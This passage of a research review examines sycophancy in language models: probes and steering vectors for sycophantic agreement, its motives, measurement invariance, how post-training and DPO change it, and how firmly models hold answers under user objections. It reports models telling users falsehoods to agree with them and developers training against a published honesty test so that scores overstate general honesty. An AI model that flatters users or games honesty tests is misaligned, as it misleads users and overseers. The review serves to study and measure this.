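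In Llama, using separate vectors also reduced sycophancy more than using one combined vector. With the combined vector, the lowest rates Baez and colleagues reached without spoiling too many answers were 11 per cent for factual sycophancy and 14 per cent for opinion sycophancy. With two vectors, they reached 9 and 7 per cent respectively.

It isn't clear why the models differ. Each model wrote its own final replies, so the probes were trained on different data. Baez and colleagues warn that some incidental features probably remain. The objections came from the same ten phrases in both types of conversation, so Gemma's common direction could represent giving in after an objection. The separation in Llama isn't evidence against a single truth direction, because a model can endorse an opinion without saying anything false.

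### Modes of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy more finely, by motive, in *Gotta Catch them all*. They put Gemma 2 9B in 948 situations with some social pressure to agree, and used personas to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onwards, probes identified the persona perfectly, while a language model that read only the replies was right 57.8 per cent of the time.

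Perfect separation is weak evidence here because each persona had its own instructions, and a probe could have detected their wording. When the researchers removed the personas and used the situation to give the model a motive, probes were still 96.7 per cent accurate, but the situations were also worded differently.

Their results on what the modes share are more useful. All three shared a dominant direction and differed mainly along directions with less variation, which resembles a bifactor model. They also used largely the same attention heads. Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two modes, and none was specific to either of those. One of those two, approval-seeking agreement, nevertheless had the most compact representation, since adding its eight main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the shift in behaviour.

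### One mechanism can write several directions

Two behaviours can share attention heads and still have separate directions. Pandey found that agreeing with opinions on disputed questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, involved many of the heads that respond to factual errors. But the direction for opinions was almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine between −0.14 and 0.14 in every model tested. The average cosine between the vectors that the top 20 heads wrote for factual sycophancy and for factual judgement ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across models.

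Suppose a head adds the vector (4, 3) to the activations when a user gets a fact wrong, and (−3, 4) when a user states a disputed opinion. Both vectors have length 5, so the head gets the same importance score in both cases. But the vectors are at right angles, so a probe for one would miss the other. Two different heads could also write along the same direction. A count of shared heads is therefore evidence about which components a model uses, and the cosine between the vectors is needed as evidence about what those components write.

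This distinction doesn't fully explain the disagreement over probes. Probes that Pandey trained on the sycophancy prompts scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on factual statements in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is close to what Ying and colleagues found in chat models. Pandey suggests that probes trained on all the activations learn too many features specific to their task, while differences between averages capture what the tasks share. But Pandey's successful probes were also logistic regressions trained on all the activations at one layer, so the type of probe can't be the whole explanation.

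The examples probably matter more. Pandey compared prompts in which the user was right with prompts in which the user was wrong, whether or not the model agreed. Ying and colleagues used only questions on which the model switched to the user's answer, which Llama-3.3-70B did in 8.5 per cent of cases. The users claimed to be experts, and the model switched more often when it was less confident, so it may sometimes have been persuaded. In those cases its new answer was not a lie, and a truth probe should not flag it.

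Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so ignorance probably doesn't explain them. But a confident model can still be persuaded. Researchers could check for this by asking the model afterwards, in a neutral setting, whether the expert was right.

### Measurement invariance

To ask whether post-training changes the structure of truthfulness, researchers have to compare measurements from two kinds of model. This requires measurement invariance, which the audit of HarmBench tested between developers. *Position* (2025) gives a formal definition from 1993, which we can write as

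P(X | F, g) = P(X | F)

where X is the score, F is the latent variable and g is the group. In a factor model with an intercept,

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢF + eᵢ

a weaker form called metric invariance requires only the loadings λᵢ to be the same in both groups. Comparing the groups' averages also requires equal intercepts τᵢ, which is called scalar invariance.

Suppose a sycophancy test gives a score of 60 + 10F in base models and 75 + 10F in chat models, where F is the model's honesty. Within each group, more honest models score higher, and the test looks equally good in both. But a base model and a chat model with the same F differ by 15 points. If the loading (the multiplier on F) were 10 in one group and 2 in the other, the same difference in honesty would produce a score difference five times as large in the first group.

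Large violations occur in other tests. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk. Between 81 and 90 per cent of the variation between models came from a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people. Honesty tests with fixed options could have the same problem, particularly if the honest answer is usually in the same position.

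Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, points out that the human survey index it uses isn't invariant across countries either, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. Without invariance, a score can still be a fair count of failures on a particular test. Invariance matters when researchers treat a difference in scores as a difference in the underlying trait.

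### Truth probes in base and chat models

Ying and colleagues trained separate probes on the base and chat models and tested whether the relationship between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods had changed. This is looser than the strictest test of invariance, which would be to train a probe on a base model and apply it unchanged to the chat version.

In the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap between the average scores for lies and honest answers shrank from about 0.9 standard deviations to 0.4 and 0.3. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

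The result depends partly on the probe. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only with a much heavier penalty on large weights. Even in the base models, 0.74 is a weak result, so post-training can't be the only reason factual probes miss sycophancy.

Choosing examples for comparisons like this is also difficult. If each model supplies its own switched answers, the base and chat examples come from different questions. Giving both models the chat model's answers keeps the text the same, but the base model is then reading another model's lies. It might treat a wrong answer as false when reading it but as true when choosing an answer itself. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses identical text at every stage of training, which isolates changes in the model but can't show what happens when each model chooses its own answer.

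### Training against sycophancy

Pandey compared models before and after training that reduced sycophancy. The first row of the table compares two releases that Meta built from the same base model. For the other rows, Pandey used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two replies. The better reply here was the one that corrected a user who was wrong or agreed with a user who was right.

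| Model | Sycophancy before (%) | Sycophancy after (%) | Internal measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B to 3.3 70B | 39 | 3.5 | Shared top heads, out of 72 | 57 | 51 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 2 | AUROC, sycophancy probe on false statements | 0.844 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52 | 28 | AUROC, sycophancy probe on false statements | 0.674 | 0.648 |

Sycophancy fell by 93 per cent in Mistral and 46 per cent in Gemma, but the probes still transferred almost as well as before. Training on the same prompts with randomly swapped preferences changed the AUROC by 0.002 at most. Sycophancy rose 3.6-fold when further preference training turned Mistral 7B into Zephyr 7B, but the relationship between the two rankings of heads stayed the same.

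These results don't contradict Ying and colleagues. Both DPO experiments started from chat models, so any separation that post-training causes could already have happened. The DPO training was also light, with 1,000 pairs of replies and small adjustments to parts of the attention layers. Pandey's probes detect whether the user is wrong, which a model can represent equally well before and after it learns to point out the mistake. The experiments show that developers can greatly change sycophantic behaviour without disturbing this representation, but they didn't test whether full post-training changes it.

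Pandey did find one internal change. Before the training, removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral slightly increased the gap between its responses to true and false statements. After the training, removing it reduced the gap by 18 per cent. The probe results stayed the same, so stable transfer doesn't show that the model still uses the direction in the same way.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separates what a model represents from how it turns that into an answer. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes detected truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information when answering. Post-training largely corrected this. When Laubrock swapped activations between versions of a model, the improvement from the middle layers onwards came from the positions after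 the statement, where the model prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models traced.

Post-training can also worsen this use of information. On a different task, in which models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, post-training reduced their average ability to tell the two apart, though probes could still do so. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples from news articles to one model's training data improved its answers about newspapers and textbooks, but made it rank chat messages the wrong way round. Honesty training on one kind of situation could similarly improve some behaviours and reverse others, even if the model's representation of truth hardly changed.

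### How firmly a model holds its answer

Behavioural tests can also measure different things before and after post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of models from five lineages. They defined a model's lead as

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

and the push as the amount by which a user's suggestion reduces it. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2 in both a base model with a lead of 1 and a chat model with a lead of 4. Only the base model switches, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

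Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, depending on the model lineage and dataset, while accuracy changed much less in most cases. As a result, when the suggestion came in the same message as the question, chat models switched answers less often than their base models, even where the push was at least as strong.

In conversation, the order reversed. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers. Chat models changed more than half of their least firmly held answers, and between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest ones. The effect was stronger when the user suggested a different answer. Chat models followed "I think the answer is X" in 12 to 52 per cent of cases when it came with the question, and in 61 to 100 per cent when it came as a reply.

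Post-training can seem to reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on where the suggestion appears. Yao and colleagues conclude that deferring to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving in to an objection comes from post-training.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied 741 versions of models from 30 lineages and found instead that in most lineages, models already gave in to objections before post-training. Yao and colleagues tested whether a model would stand by its own correct answer to a factual question, whereas Huang and Cai tested whether it would stand by a moral verdict that they wrote for it and that it may never have favoured. Base and chat models are also hard to separate, because developers can add examples of instructions and replies before post-training begins. In OLMo 3 7B, a user's disagreement raised the chance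 of abandoning a verdict by 24 percentage points before these examples were added and by 59 points right after.

### Comparing honesty scores between models

Two models with the same average can also fail on different questions. Huang and Cai measured how much each of 240 moral scenarios made a model give in, then tried to predict the pattern in released models from their earlier versions and from relatives, meaning other models trained on the same base. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from its own version at the preference stage of training removed 85 per cent of the remaining prediction error, while predicting from a relative removed only 19 per cent. An audit of one model is therefore a poor guide to where a close relative will fail, even if their average scores match.

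Psychologists would call this differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder for one group than for another at the same overall level. It is a particular problem when developers train against a published honesty test. Suppose such training raises a model's score on a flattery test by 15 points and changes nothing else. The model's average across three tests rises by five points, so it appears more honest in general. The model does flatter less, but that is no reason to expect it to bluff or conceal less.

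Before treating a gap between two models as a difference in honesty, researchers should check whether it remains when they compare answers held with equal firmness and move the user's suggestion from the question to a later reply. They should also report results for each behaviour and question separately, because an average can make a gap that appears on only one kind of question look more general than it is. The same cut-off for probe scores may catch most lies in one model and few in another, so researchers should set it separately for each model, using examples of that model's own lies.

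A formal test of invariance across groups of models is difficult with so few independent models. With 25 in each group, the correlation between two honesty tests could fall from 0.5 in one group to zero in the other, and the difference would not be statistically significant. Researchers can instead give the base and chat versions of one model the same several hundred situations and compare how the honesty behaviours correlate across situations in each version. That would test whether claim (b), that a single tendency explains which situations produce lies, holds equally well before and after post-training.
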